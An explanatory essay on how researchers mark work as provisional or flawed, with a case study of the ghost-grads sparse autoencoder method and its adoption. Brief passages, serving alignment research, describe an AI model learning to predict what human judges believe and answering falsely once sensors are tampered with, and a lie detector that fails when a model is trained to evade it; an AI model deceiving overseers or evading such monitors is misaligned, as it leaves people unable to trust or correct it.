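# Conventions for marking research as provisional or known to be flawed, and whether they change later work

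## What does it mean to mark research as provisional or flawed?

Researchers often publish work that they know to be unfinished, uncertain or faulty, and they have several conventions for telling readers so. A *status mark* is any statement by the authors that the work is incomplete, that they doubt it, that the result holds only under certain conditions, that the method fails somewhere, or that a question is still unsolved. Scientists in every field write status marks. They matter a good deal in machine learning and in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what their makers intend), because people in both fields build quickly on each other's results, often from blog posts and preprints that no referee has read.

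Most of these statements take one of four forms. One is the *epistemic-status header*, a line at the top of a post in which the author states how confident they are and, often, how much work they did. *Epistemic status*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, collects about a dozen real examples. One author wrote only "Divine revelation." Another reported spending about five hours on the work and three more on editing it. A third was "Writing off-the-cuff about issues I haven't thought about in a while" and asked for pushback.

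A *limitations section* is a separate part of a paper in which the authors state what weakens or limits their results. The main conferences in natural language processing, the branch of machine learning that deals with text, began to require one in late 2022 (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, *What Limits Us?*, 2026). *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to do machine-learning research, has a short example. Its limitations paragraph covers constraints of the supervision method, dependence on a single teacher model (a model whose outputs another model learns from) and open questions about scaling.

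A *known-failure analysis* sets out a proposed solution and shows exactly where it fails. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a long report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit, is organised this way. It addresses the problem of training a model to report honestly what it knows, including things that humans cannot check. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker" looks for a case in which it works poorly. For example, the builder might reward answers that human judges believe to be right. The breaker can reply that the model may learn to predict what the judges will believe, which earns the same reward in training but produces false answers once someone has tampered with the judges' cameras. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) had earlier taken a similar approach to the problem of building an AI system that lets its makers switch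 it off, presenting attempts that "fail in enlightening ways".

An *open-problem list* names questions that its authors believe are unsolved and invites others to work on them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is such a list for the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. Its entries include real-time monitoring of AI systems for "potentially unsafe cognition".

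### Five messages that readers confuse

A reader who learns that a result is "preliminary" doesn't know what to do about it, because the word can mean at least five different things, and each calls for a different response.

Suppose a team builds a lie detector for a language model. The detector is a small program that reads the model's internal activity while the model answers a question, and flags the answer if that activity suggests the model has information that contradicts it. On the team's test questions, the detector flags 90 percent of the lies. The team could mark this result in five different ways.

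| Message | What the team might write | What someone who wants to build on it should do |
|---|---|---|
| The work is unfinished | We planned four sets of test questions and have run one. | Ask when the other three are due, or run them. Look for a newer version before publishing anything that depends on the 90 percent. |
| The author is unsure | We think the detector responds to lying, but it may respond to the odd phrasing of our questions. | Repeat the experiment with reworded questions before putting months of work on top of it. |
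| The result holds only within a stated scope | We tested trivia questions in English on two small models. | Rely on the figure for that setting. For medical questions, or a large model, assume nothing and measure again. |
| The method fails in a stated case | If developers train the model to evade the detector, it catches almost nothing. | Find out whether the planned use includes that case. If it does, repair the method or drop it. |
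| The question is unsolved | Nobody knows how to tell a lie from an honest mistake by internal activity alone. | Work on the question, or design a system that does not need the answer. |

Mixing these up wastes effort. A builder who mistakes the known failure for ordinary doubt may rerun the original test, get 90 percent again, and feel reassured, even though that test doesn't include the case in which the detector fails. A builder who mistakes the scope statement for doubt repeats an experiment that nobody had reason to question. The unsolved question need not count against the detector at all, since the 90 percent result could be reliable even if the question is still open.

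"Unfinished" and "unsure" are probably the easiest pair to confuse. The essayist Gwern distinguishes them on his website with two labels, which he explains in *About This Website*. A "status" label runs from "notes" through "draft" and "in progress" to "finished", and a "confidence" label runs from "certain" down to "impossible". So a polished essay can defend an idea that its author thinks unlikely, and rough notes can consist of undisputed facts. Issa Rice borrowed the status label for another personal site, but on the page called *Status*, "draft" means content that might be incomplete, unpolished or incorrect, which combines the two meanings again. Rice acknowledges that simple labels are quick and standard but can lack the precision a reader needs.

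A scope statement can also leave readers unsure whether a method fails outside its scope or is merely untested there. Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022), in *REAL ML*, interviewed or surveyed 30 researchers in and around machine learning about what a limitation is, and found no agreed definition. One participant had evaluated a model only on Western music and knew that this limited the claims. That limitation describes what was tested and implies nothing about how the model would handle other music. Another participant, speaking of theoretical work, defined a limitation as the point where "the assumptions are removed, your stuff doesn't work anymore", which means the work is known to fail outside its scope. Authors often write both kinds in the same form ("we consider only ..."), so someone building on the work cannot tell from the wording whether to test it outside its scope or avoid using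 it there.

Known failures and unsolved questions also overlap. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest on its honesty problem, ARC called the problem unsolved "in the worst case" because it could describe a failing case for every training strategy it had thought of. Those failures are decent evidence that the question is open, but they don't show that no strategy can work, and ARC had explored only a small part of the possible ones. ARC added that the failing situations might or might not come up in practice. A builder needs to know this too, and a bare statement that a method fails leaves it out.

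The four conventions do not correspond one-to-one with the five messages. An author can put any of the five into a header, and a limitations section usually contains several at once, so the reader has to work out which is which. In *ML-AutoResearch*, for example, dependence on one teacher model is a limit on scope, while the scaling questions are open.

### Why authors mark their work

The simplest reason to mark research as provisional is to release it early, or to release it at all. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic asks readers to treat its short notes on work in progress like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper". Some notes describe research on which the team expects to publish more. Others make minor points that would probably never become a paper, and would likely go unpublished without this format.

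Authors also want to keep others from repeating failed approaches. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published informal findings that they thought were unsuited to a paper but useful to the community. They had tested sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few more interpretable components. The autoencoders did poorly on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those seen in training. A participant in the *REAL ML* study said they often wanted to know about other people's failed experiments so they would know what not to try.

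Authors also mark work as provisional to get help with it. ARC offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for new strategies and told entrants to ask "dumb" questions. Headers can invite help on a smaller scale. *Epistemic status* suggests that commenters feel more welcome to point out flaws, and do it more generously, when an author admits uncertainty. Rice even leaves empty pages online so that visitors can say which ones deserve work.

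Readers should be most careful when the motive for marking research as provisional or flawed is self-protection. Devon Zuegel's essay *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing* describes a benign version, in which a header lets a writer float an idea without fully standing behind it, so that an attack on the piece is less of an attack on the person. In peer review, the motive is more calculated. The author checklist of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which *ML-AutoResearch* reproduces, acknowledges that authors may fear rejection if they are fully honest about limitations, but warns that it may be worse if a reviewer discovers a limitation they didn't acknowledge. Reviewers have instructions not to penalise honesty.

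Over half of the participants in *REAL ML* raised that fear anyway. One tried to disclose only a few limitations, even when aware of others, to avoid giving reviewers "fuel". Another usually stopped at three or four. Smith and colleagues also cite the writing researchers Lingard and Watling, who describe three approaches to limitations sections. Some authors confess and beg forgiveness, some raise a limitation only to dismiss it, and some reflect on how the uncertainty affects their findings. Only the last approach is much help to someone building on the work, and the other two are common. Authors therefore choose which limitations to list partly with reviewers in mind, and they may leave out the most damaging one.

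Not everyone agrees that more marks would be better. A participant with a background in cognitive psychology objected to warnings about things researchers have never tested, comparing them to health advice for pregnant women that persisted for decades before anyone checked it and found no risk. Omitting a warning can let bad work through, but adding a speculative one can also discourage good work. The objection is strongest against vague doubts about everything outside the experiment, and much weaker against warnings about a known failure that someone has already demonstrated.

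### Noticed, repeated, acted on

Whatever the author's motive, a mark changes later work only if readers notice it, those who cite the work repeat the mark, and someone acts differently because of it.

Readers don't always notice a warning. The explainer *Epistemic status* cautions that they often accept a post's conclusions without much criticism, especially from an author with expertise or standing, even when a note at the top describes the contents as rough thoughts. It adds that a header can make the writer falsely confident of having warned people enough, and recommends repeating serious doubts in the body of the text. Researchers can test whether warnings register by showing people the same finding with and without one and asking what they believe.

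Repeating a warning matters because many people meet a result second-hand, in the sentence or passage where a later paper mentions it (its *citation context*). A careful reader of the lie-detector paper could heed its warning about evasion without mentioning it in print. But if that reader then writes only that "detectors catch 90 percent of lies", people who rely on that sentence get the number without the warning, and the mark has influenced only the first reader. Later papers show whether the warning was repeated, so anyone can compare their wording with the original statement.

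Repeating a warning also takes little effort. An author can call a result preliminary in one sentence and base a whole method on it in the next. How a researcher would act on a warning depends on what it says. They might wait for the remaining tests, replicate the result, measure again outside the stated scope, design around the failure, or take up the open question. ARC's contest is a rare case in which researchers had to act. To win a prize, a strategy had to handle every counterexample ARC had described, and later entries also had to handle any new counterexample ARC posted in the comments. No such rule exists outside contests, so a researcher may cite a known failure and carry on without addressing it.

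This third step is the hardest to measure. A mark's effect is the difference between how later researchers use the marked paper and how they would have used the identical paper without the mark, but we can observe only the first.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* follows up a finding by Tice and colleagues (2026) that training a model on invented documents about misaligned AI makes it behave worse, while documents about aligned AI may make it behave better. The earlier work had not established whether the effect occurs in the most capable models or lasts through their later training, so OpenAI ran what it calls "preliminary" experiments on these questions. Researchers building on earlier work should respond to a limit of scope in this way, but OpenAI trains such models and had good reason to try the technique on them whether or not anyone had written the limit down.

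Comparing marked papers with unmarked ones does not reliably show whether marks change later work, because authors do not mark papers at random. They put more warnings on shakier work, which other researchers may avoid anyway, so the comparison can overstate the warnings' effect. The effect of open-problem lists is also easy to overstate, because their authors tend to choose questions that already interest people, and some of the research that follows would have happened regardless. Warnings can also have effects that go uncounted. A researcher who drops a project after reading about a known failure publishes nothing, so a successful warning may leave no trace in the literature.

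Three kinds of evidence can partly substitute for the missing comparison, but each has a weakness. An experiment can assign a warning to readers at random, but it records what they believe after a few minutes, while research programmes run for years. A new rule allows a before-and-after comparison, as when the language-processing conferences made limitations sections compulsory in late 2022, but much else about the field changed at the same time, including the release of ChatGPT that November. The most direct evidence is a later paper whose authors state that a particular warning made them change their design. This connects one mark to one decision, but it depends on their own account of their reasons.

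## What does an epistemic-status header tell a reader?

Epistemic-status headers began as labels for old writing. In *Epistemic State*, the pseudonymous blogger muflax (2011) explained that he didn't want to throw away texts just because he had changed his mind, but that readers might think he still endorsed them if he left them up unmarked. So he labelled his pages with his current attitude to them. The page explaining this is itself marked "finished" and "believed", so he was already separating completion from belief.

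Gwern acknowledges in *About This Website* that he took the idea from muflax. He kept some of muflax's labels for writing that makes no ordinary claims, such as "log" for collections of data or links, and "fiction". For everything else, he replaced muflax's degrees of belief with a scale of eight terms. Seven, such as "highly likely" and "remote", come from the Kesselman List of Estimative Words, and the eighth, "possible", replaces the list's wordier "Chances a Little Better [or Less]". He also ranks pages from 0 to 10 for importance. His confidence label covers either how well he has supported an essay or how likely its overall ideas are to be right. These can differ, because a conjecture may well be true even though the essay offers hardly any evidence for it, and someone who wants to build on the essay needs to know when the evidence is that thin.

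Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, replaced the fixed words with a line of free text. The designer Maggie Appleton calls him one of the earliest well-known bloggers to do this, and quotes statuses ranging from "total conjecture" to "pretty good, but I make no claim this is original." The evidence that he got the idea from Gwern is second-hand. It comes from a comment by the user quanticle on a proposal that Raemon (2018), in *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status*, made to LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. Quanticle also credits Gwern with adding the "log" label, which Gwern himself attributes to muflax, so the comment isn't completely reliable on the history.

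From these blogs the header spread to LessWrong, to the Alignment Forum (a companion site for alignment research, whose posts also appear on LessWrong) and to the EA Forum. It also reached people outside those communities, such as the blogger Chris Krycho, who says in his post *Epistemic Status* that he is "shamelessly stealing" it from LessWrong, Slate Star Codex and the blogger Sarah Constantin. About thirty posts and comments link to the EA Forum's explainer, including a 2024 survey of alignment work on in-context learning and a 2025 post on aligning recommender systems. These links are a rough sign of use because the explainer includes a request to link to it from headers, but some may come from discussions of the convention.

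The header's meaning changed as its use spread. The label on muflax's page showed whether he still believed the text, and he could update it when he changed his mind. Forum authors generally write a header to describe their view at the time of publication. A reader who finds "fairly confident" on a four-year-old alignment post learns what the author thought four years ago, and would have to ask whether the author still thinks so.

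A missing header is even harder to interpret. Krycho promises one only on posts he knows are controversial or that readers might take as more or less confident than he is. Issa Rice, in *Belief*, leaves the label off pages where belief doesn't apply, such as the site's front page. On a forum, an author who doesn't use a header may be confident, may have put the doubts in the text, or may never have heard of the convention.

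### What authors report

Authors use an epistemic-status header to report several things besides their confidence, and these are often more useful. The explainer *Epistemic status* recommends giving possible biases, the main reasons for the belief, relevant qualifications, the effort behind the post, and how many people gave feedback and what they thought.

Giving the reasons for a belief can help prevent what the explainer calls an information cascade. Suppose researcher A concludes that a training method is safe. B believes it because A does. C sees two researchers agreeing and accepts it too, and then A and B take C's agreement as further support. All three now agree on the strength of A's evidence alone. A header from B reading "90 percent confident" would have made this worse. If B had written "I believe this mainly because A does", C would have known to count A and B as one source.

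Authors can report effort more reliably than confidence, since they usually know roughly how long they worked. Devon Zuegel gives effort a separate line in *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing*, saying that she had been thinking about the idea for a while, dictated a draft and read it over once for minor editing. Readers can infer that any gaps are probably oversights. But effort doesn't guarantee a reliable result. Another author in the explainer's collection spent about 40 hours on a post and still described most of its estimates as best guesses.

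Outside review is useful to a reader only if the author says who the reviewers were. One EA Forum author was "more confident than usual" after showing the argument to a few people, who all agreed with it. If they were colleagues who already held that view, their agreement is weak evidence that it is correct.

Some headers aren't about the content's reliability. The user Pattern, replying to Raemon, lists legal disclaimers, warnings about politics or heavy mathematics, and instructions for reading the post. A reader may have to read through these to find the sentence about evidence.

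### A fixed scale or free text

Raemon, one of LessWrong's developers, wanted to add a status field to the form for writing posts. Authors would leave it empty or choose "Exploratory", "My Best Guess" or "Authoritative", and could then add a comment in their own words. The aim was to help both newcomers, who wouldn't understand the headers at all, and experienced users, because authors used headers in such different ways.

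quanticle supported the idea on condition that authors had to choose from the list, and would have limited any added comment to about 140 characters. On this view the labels were originally meant to let people compare posts quickly, but free text had turned them into a "bonus field" in which authors could show off their wit. LessWrong has its own parody of the habit, *Epistemic status: poetry*, in which one header reads "this post would've been a peer-reviewed paper if I had any intellectual peers."

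Vladimir Nesov, another user, objected that a fixed list of categories loses nuance, like a multiple-choice test where every option is slightly wrong. quanticle answered that this makes it harder for the writer but helps the reader, who gets fixed points for comparison. The site's software could also filter posts by category, which it can't easily do with a sentence about how the author feels.

Adam Zerner defended free text, arguing that readers can infer a lot from tone. He took a status of "Casual" to suggest little research and middling confidence, because an author with a stronger view in either direction would probably have mentioned it. Said Achmiz replied that such guesses depend on a shared culture, and that he often lacked the context himself after years of reading the site. His worry seems right to me for research posts in particular, because outsiders and newcomers are most likely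 to miss the hint.

The labels on the list had problems too. The user ESRogs asked whether anyone had checked them against existing posts, and Raemon hadn't. "Exploratory" describes a kind of post, "My Best Guess" a degree of belief, and "Authoritative" something closer to the author's standing. None of them covers scope or known failures. The lie detector team could honestly choose "Authoritative" for a detector it had tested thoroughly on two small models, even though the detector catches almost nothing once developers train a model to evade it. A short fixed list can help people decide whether to read a post, but anyone deciding whether to build on it needs the sentence that follows the label.

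### Which claim does the header cover?

The explainer quotes four headers from EA Forum posts that show how much that sentence can vary. The headers aren't specifically about alignment, but alignment researchers write on the same forums and face the same choices.

In an epistemic-status header, an information-security consultant reports a year in a junior role and five projects, each for a different client, and warns that consulting elsewhere may be very different. A handful of other consultants supported the author's views. A reader can easily see that the account of the five projects is probably accurate but generalizing from them to the whole industry is doubtful. To check the generalization, the reader could ask someone at another firm. It would also help to know whether the supportive consultants worked at the author's firm, because their agreement would then be weaker evidence. An interpretability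 researcher who had tried a method on five models from one developer could write nearly the same header.

The second author is "uncertain" and explains that the post sounds firmer than it should because most of the "weasel words" have been removed. The author also doubts whether there is a trend at all, and wants to see a cluster analysis, a statistical method for sorting similar items into groups. Few headers give a reader more to act on, since this one identifies both the weak claim and the test that nobody has run.

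A third header, on a post about recruiting for university groups, contains two marks. The first is about scope, since the author thinks much of the argument will also apply to city and national groups but is less confident about those. The second is that the percentages in one section are rough estimates, which the author hopes someone will improve by running a survey. Readers who run a city group should therefore check the argument locally, and anyone who wants to quote the percentages should wait for a survey.

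The fourth reads, in full, "Pretty confident. But also, enthusiasm on the verge of partisanship." This discloses the writer's bias but applies to every sentence in the post, so the reader can do little with it except look for a critic's view. Krycho's "extremely confident" has a similar problem. He placed it above a post that announces a new feature on his website and argues that such headers improve public conversation. He can be certain about the feature, but his claim about public conversation depends on how people behave.

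A single level of confidence is especially hard to interpret when an argument has several steps. If a conclusion needs five independent claims to be true and the author gives each a 90 percent chance, the chance that all five are true is about 59 percent (0.9⁵). An author who writes "90 percent confident" at the top could mean the typical claim or the conclusion. For long posts, the explainer therefore recommends separate notes on different sections, and it includes one itself. In the section that recommends linking the phrase "epistemic status" to a definition, the author is unsure how much harm the jargon does but "pretty confident" about the remedy.

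### Confidence beside each claim

Some people would drop the header and put all the uncertainty in the text. Gordon Seidoh Worley argued for this in a discussion with Raemon, suggesting that authors should "just be a better writer". Raemon replied with the example of a post by Sarah Constantin that sounded much more confident than she was. When some readers complained, she said she found it harder to think while adjusting her words to seem modest enough. Worley, by contrast, found that choosing words to fit the evidence helped to clarify the thought. The two writers' experiences suggest that no single rule will suit everyone who drafts a research post.

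Claim-by-claim marking has a clear advantage for readers. Luke Muehlhauser (2017) developed the fullest version of it in "Reasoning Transparency", a guide published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He wants an analysis to show how readers should update their views in response to it. He recommends that authors open with a summary that links to the supporting sections, show which considerations matter most, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support they have for it.

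The last recommendation goes well beyond a header. Muehlhauser lists seventeen kinds of support, which authors can combine. They include careful study of research the author feels qualified to assess, a quick skim of research the author can barely assess, expert opinion, a vague impression from conversations, and a source the author has forgotten but remembers trusting. In one report, he wrote that a sleep-measuring device "supposedly (I haven't checked)" agrees well with the standard laboratory method. He points out that such a phrase would rarely appear in a scientific paper, but it shows a reader which claim to look up.

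He also shows how to make confidence checkable. In a report on insomnia treatments, he said he had found about 70 systematic reviews and thought the list was fairly complete. "Fairly complete" is too vague to test, but a footnote added a prediction that anyone with a search engine could check. He was 70 percent confident that he had missed fewer than five reviews meeting certain conditions of date and size.

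The lie-detector team could do the same. Its header might be "fairly confident, three weeks' work". The team would then write, for each claim, that it had measured the 90 percent itself, that it had only an intuition that the detector responds to lying rather than odd phrasing, and that it hadn't tried a large model. A reader would act differently on each of these statements.

The drawback is the work involved. Muehlhauser's extreme example is a 125-endnote review of the Against Malaria Foundation by the charity evaluator GiveWell, and he thinks most analysts shouldn't go that far. He saves precision for claims that matter to the conclusion. When he called one insomnia therapy "plausibly" the most common in clinical practice, he knew that one to three hours of research could have made him more certain, but the report didn't depend on the claim.

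A header and claim-level marks can be used together, but many authors use the header so that they can leave doubts out of the text. The 2026 style guide on Gwern's site calls for "unhedged" prose, with Kesselman's words for probabilities. Such a page is easier to read from the top, but someone who follows a link to the middle, or sees one sentence quoted elsewhere, may read an unqualified claim and never see the header.

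### Careful readers or trusting ones

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, the journalist Ezra Klein described posts that begin with "epistemic status, 60%" and continue with 5,000 words of very aggressive argument. He asked whether such headers make readers careful or lead them to decide that such a self-critical author must be right.

Klein worries that many readers find a figure such as 1 in 30 more convincing than "a low but real chance", even when there are no data behind it. He mentions the philosopher Toby Ord, who published estimates of how likely various catastrophes are. Authors could avoid this problem by using words instead of numbers, but that would not address Klein's other worry, that any admission of doubt can make an author seem trustworthy, whether or not it contains a number.

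Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, replied to Klein's criticisms as a whole by saying that people in a large community differ, so a criticism that fits some of them will be wrong for others, but this doesn't address how readers react. A better reply is that trusting an author is different from believing a claim. If a careful author gives an idea a 60 percent chance, a reader can reasonably trust the author more and still think the idea only slightly more likely than not to be true. Klein's objection holds if readers treat the 60 percent idea as established because they trust its author.

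Zuegel's experience partly fits his account. She received a lot of praise for her headers and found this "hilarious", since she had adopted them as a "hack" for publishing half-formed ideas. For years she had held back an essay arguing that totalitarian government might make sense at a very small scale, as in Singapore. She had researched it properly, but she could argue the opposite just as well. Then she noticed that she was happy to explain the idea to a friend, because in conversation she could say how unsure she was, and she realised she could do the same on her blog. The praise shows that readers liked her candour, but not that they believed her claims more.

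She defends the practice despite its origin. A reader who can see how an author reached a conclusion can say which step they reject, and one who knows that a post was written quickly is less likely to be indignant about obvious gaps. Rice makes a related argument against people who dislike weak posts with apologetic headers. Without the header, many of those authors would publish nothing, and some of their posts contain valuable ideas. This is a good defence of publishing rough work, but it gives readers more to sort through, and a joke or a vague "exploratory" in the header doesn't help them. The explainer's author also noticed that most of the headers in its collection express a lot of uncertainty. If nearly all headers do, readers can't use them to tell a guess from a result that the author has checked.

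None of these writers cites a count of headers or an experiment on forum readers. Klein describes an impression, Zuegel describes her own audience, and Raemon thought that joke headers had become more common over the previous year. An experiment testing Klein's objection would have to ask readers separately how much they trust the author and how much they believe the claim. Some testimony suggests that the header may have no effect in either direction, since quanticle reported ignoring most of them.

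## How was a technique released as preliminary taken up?

Anthropic uses a single notice to ask readers to treat every note in an issue of *Circuits Updates* like remarks at a lab meeting, whereas an epistemic-status header covers only one post. It was still using the January 2024 wording in June 2026. The January 2024 issue included a note on *ghost grads*, a method for training sparse autoencoders. Other researchers were using the method by the start of February. Anthropic had dropped it by April, but it still appeared in other people's work a year later.

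### Why features die

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, the activations of its neurons. Single neurons are hard to interpret because they often respond to unrelated things. One neuron in a small model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to break each list down into *features* (also called neurons or latents), hoping that each feature will stand for one thing.

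*A note on ghost grads*, an explainer for people who implement the method, sets out the standard design. With slightly simpler symbols, it is:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

Here x is the list of activations, and W(x − b) + c gives every feature a score. ReLU keeps positive scores and sets negative ones to zero, so a feature with a negative score is off. The matrix D holds one direction per feature. The sum of the active features' directions, plus b, is x̂, an approximation of x. Training minimizes the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the total activity in f. The penalty keeps most features off at any one time.

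The penalty can also make a feature's score negative on every input. Training adjusts a weight by its gradient, which measures how a small change in the weight would affect the loss. If a feature's score is −2, a small change leaves it negative and ReLU still outputs zero. The gradient is therefore zero, so training doesn't raise the score again. The feature is now *dead*, and takes up space and computing power without contributing anything.

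Anthropic's earlier remedy for dead features was *resampling*, periodically giving them new weights aimed at data that the live features reconstruct badly. Even with resampling, Anthropic found that more than half the features in a very large autoencoder could easily be dead.

Ghost grads gives dead features a gradient by adding an extra term to the loss:

1. Run the autoencoder as usual and compute the residual, x − x̂, which is what the live features failed to reconstruct.
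2. Run it again with only the dead features, defined in the January note as those that had not activated for 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Replace ReLU with the exponential function. A score of −2 now gives about 0.135, and a higher score gives more, so the gradient is no longer zero.
3. Scale the combined output of the dead features to half the length of the residual.
4. Measure the squared error between this scaled output and the residual.
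5. Rescale that error to match the ordinary reconstruction error, and add it to the loss. The scaling factors in this step and step 3 count as constants when computing gradients.

The extra term turns dead features towards whatever the live ones don't capture. Step 3 makes the dead features' output too small to match the residual, so training also tends to raise their scores until they activate again.

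Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton, who wrote the January note, reported that ghost grads left very few dead features, "often zero!", and worked at least as well as resampling for the same number of live features. The method roughly doubled the compute needed. They did not state how confident they were or which models they had tested. In another note in the same issue, Jermyn, Templeton and two colleagues said they had "moderate" confidence in their descriptions of features in an eight-layer model, and compared those descriptions to a biologist's field notes. The only warning about ghost grads was the general notice, which applied to every note in the issue and contained nothing about what to check.

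### Adoption within days

On 2 February, Bloom (2024) released twelve autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI language model, in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. He had learned of ghost grads only the week before. He had recently needed 20 hours to train an autoencoder with 50,000 features, and now needed three to train one with 25,000. He gave much of the credit to ghost grads, along with two other changes to the start of training. Where he recommends the method, he presents it as useful advice from Anthropic and doesn't mention the notice.

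By the next day, someone had found an error in Bloom's code. It applied ReLU before the exponential, so a dead feature's score of −2 became zero and then e⁰ = 1, and a small change in the score still had no effect. Bloom ran further experiments and corrected the post. The autoencoders were still quite good, but the later layers had few dead features largely because he had also halved the total number of features. Ghost grads did reduce dead features when he implemented them correctly.

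The corrected post explains all this, but the training description on the model card, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, still gives ghost gradients as the way to avoid dead neurons and doesn't mention the bug. The autoencoders also remain available, and Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB* page still hosted the first of them in 2026.

*A note on ghost grads* reports a different mistake from Bloom's in "a couple" of independent implementations, which included the constant b in the dead features' output before comparing it with the residual. Researchers who tried such code learned little about ghost grads itself, whether their results were good or bad. A notice calling the method preliminary would not have helped them find the mistake.

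### A bug that improved the results

Anthropic's own code also had a bug, which Tom Conerly explained in the February issue. It marked every feature as dead at the start of training, so ghost grads applied to all of them. When the team removed the bug, training loss got worse. Anthropic also narrowed its claim, saying that ghost grads had been "a big improvement" on one-layer models but made little difference in initial experiments on larger ones. The team did not understand well when or why the technique helped.

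This warning was far more useful than the notice. Someone using a one-layer model could expect a benefit, while someone using a larger model had a reason to test ghost grads against resampling before relying on it. The note also left an odd result to explain, since one would not expect a bug to improve training.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan did both the comparison and the explaining in the spring of 2024, in Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*. The team had modelled its update on Anthropic's, and in a similar notice in the accompanying summary, it asks readers not to take the contents as "polished pieces of research we're willing to stake our reputation on". The team says it expects to be wrong about at least some of its results and has tried to state its confidence in each.

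Rajamanoharan replaced a language model's activations with an autoencoder's output and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text, taking into account how many features were active at once. Ghost grads did better than training with no remedy for dead features but usually worse than resampling. He worked through the gradient and noticed that the push on each dead feature shrank as the number of dead features grew. If only one feature was dead, its update was about a thousand times larger than if a thousand were dead. There is no obvious reason why a dead feature should need a stronger push when fewer others are dead.

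He fixed this by multiplying the extra loss by the fraction of features that were dead. This made ghost grads about as good as resampling, and the result held from a one-layer model up to one with 2.8 billion parameters.

It also led him to conjecture that Anthropic's bug had helped because treating every feature as dead spreads the push over many more features, which accidentally corrects some of the excess. Under the original method, performance kept improving as he extended the period in which all features counted as dead, up to 100,000 steps. With his fix, extending it made little difference. This is good evidence for his conjecture, because the benefit should disappear if the fix has already removed the excess.

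Google DeepMind still kept resampling as its default because it found no compelling reason to switch, even to the improved version. The team also used resampling in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, a full paper published in April 2024.

### Superseded, but not gone

In March 2024, after fixing bugs and making other changes to its training process, Anthropic reported that it no longer saw meaningful gains from several techniques it had recommended. It described them as real improvements to the old process that other changes had "superseded". The team then added a line above its January and February notes on ghost grads, telling readers that its views had changed and where to find the update. The January note still includes the claim that ghost grads works "significantly better" than resampling.

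The April issue described the new training process. The team thought the most important change was letting the directions in D have any length and including that length in the penalty. Fewer than 1 percent of features were dead at the end of training, so Anthropic used neither resampling nor ghost grads. The team hadn't tested every change separately, so it isn't clear which ones kept the number of dead features low.

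"Superseded" meant that ghost grads added nothing to Anthropic's new process, not that they didn't work. People who trained autoencoders differently could still have many dead features. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI kept the central idea and simplified the rest. Their loss, AuxK, also fits dead features to the residual, but it typically uses only the 512 dead features with the highest scores and gives the extra term a small fixed weight, usually 1/32. It adds about 10 percent to the compute required, whereas Anthropic had estimated that ghost grads doubled it. That June, Anthropic's researchers called AuxK a "variant of Ghost Grads" on their Transformer Circuits Thread, but they had not implemented it.

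AuxK is now common enough that *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) calls it the "community recipe". The paper also shows why people still want it. In standard autoencoders trained without AuxK on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, between 61 and 83 percent of the features were dead, depending on the layer. In larger autoencoders trained with AuxK, almost none were.

Some researchers kept using the name "ghost grads" for what was really AuxK. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) does this in an appendix, where training with the loss gave fewer dead features and better scores than training without it. Those results are good support for using AuxK there, and Anthropic's change of view about the original method is no reason to distrust them. But a reader who sees only the name can't tell which method a paper used, or whether the March update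 applies.

Other papers stayed closer to the original. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) uses Rajamanoharan's version but replaces the exponential with a function that grows more slowly, to avoid numerical problems. Rajamanoharan had run into similar problems when supposedly dead features fired strongly, and had capped the exponential. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024) describes ghost gradients as an improvement on resampling and reports training with and without them.

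The change of view had less visible influence on two vision projects from April 2025. *Prisma* (2025), an open-source toolkit, came with autoencoders whose training included ghost gradients "to prevent dead features", and *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) gives the same reason for using them. Both descriptions are one line long, and neither mentions that Anthropic had stopped using the method a year earlier. The method may well have helped in that setting, but other people now build on these autoencoders and so accept the training choices behind them. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), for example, uses ready-made autoencoders from *Prisma*.

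Software may have helped keep the method in use. SAELens, a public library for training autoencoders, offered ghost grads as an option until version 6, when its maintainers removed it along with other "rarely used and legacy options". They explained that best practices had changed quickly and that so many settings confused new users. SAELens' *Releases* (2025) lists version 6.14 under October 2025, so version 6 came out before then, but the option could still have remained available for more than a year after Anthropic changed its view.

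### Did the warnings make a difference?

The lab-meeting notice did not noticeably slow adoption, and there was little reason for it to. Bloom could train an autoencoder in an afternoon, and even his earlier 20-hour runs had cost only about $10, so it was sensible to try a rough idea. The notice might have prompted him to do a run without ghost grads for comparison before crediting the method with the improvement, but he made that comparison only after someone had found the bug.

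The February warning is more likely to have mattered, because Rajamanoharan tested what it had left uncertain. He also knew of Anthropic's accidental finding about applying the method to all features, which the same note had reported. But he said the worry about larger models applies to any training technique for autoencoders, and his team already used resampling, so it had good reason to compare the method with resampling even without the warning.

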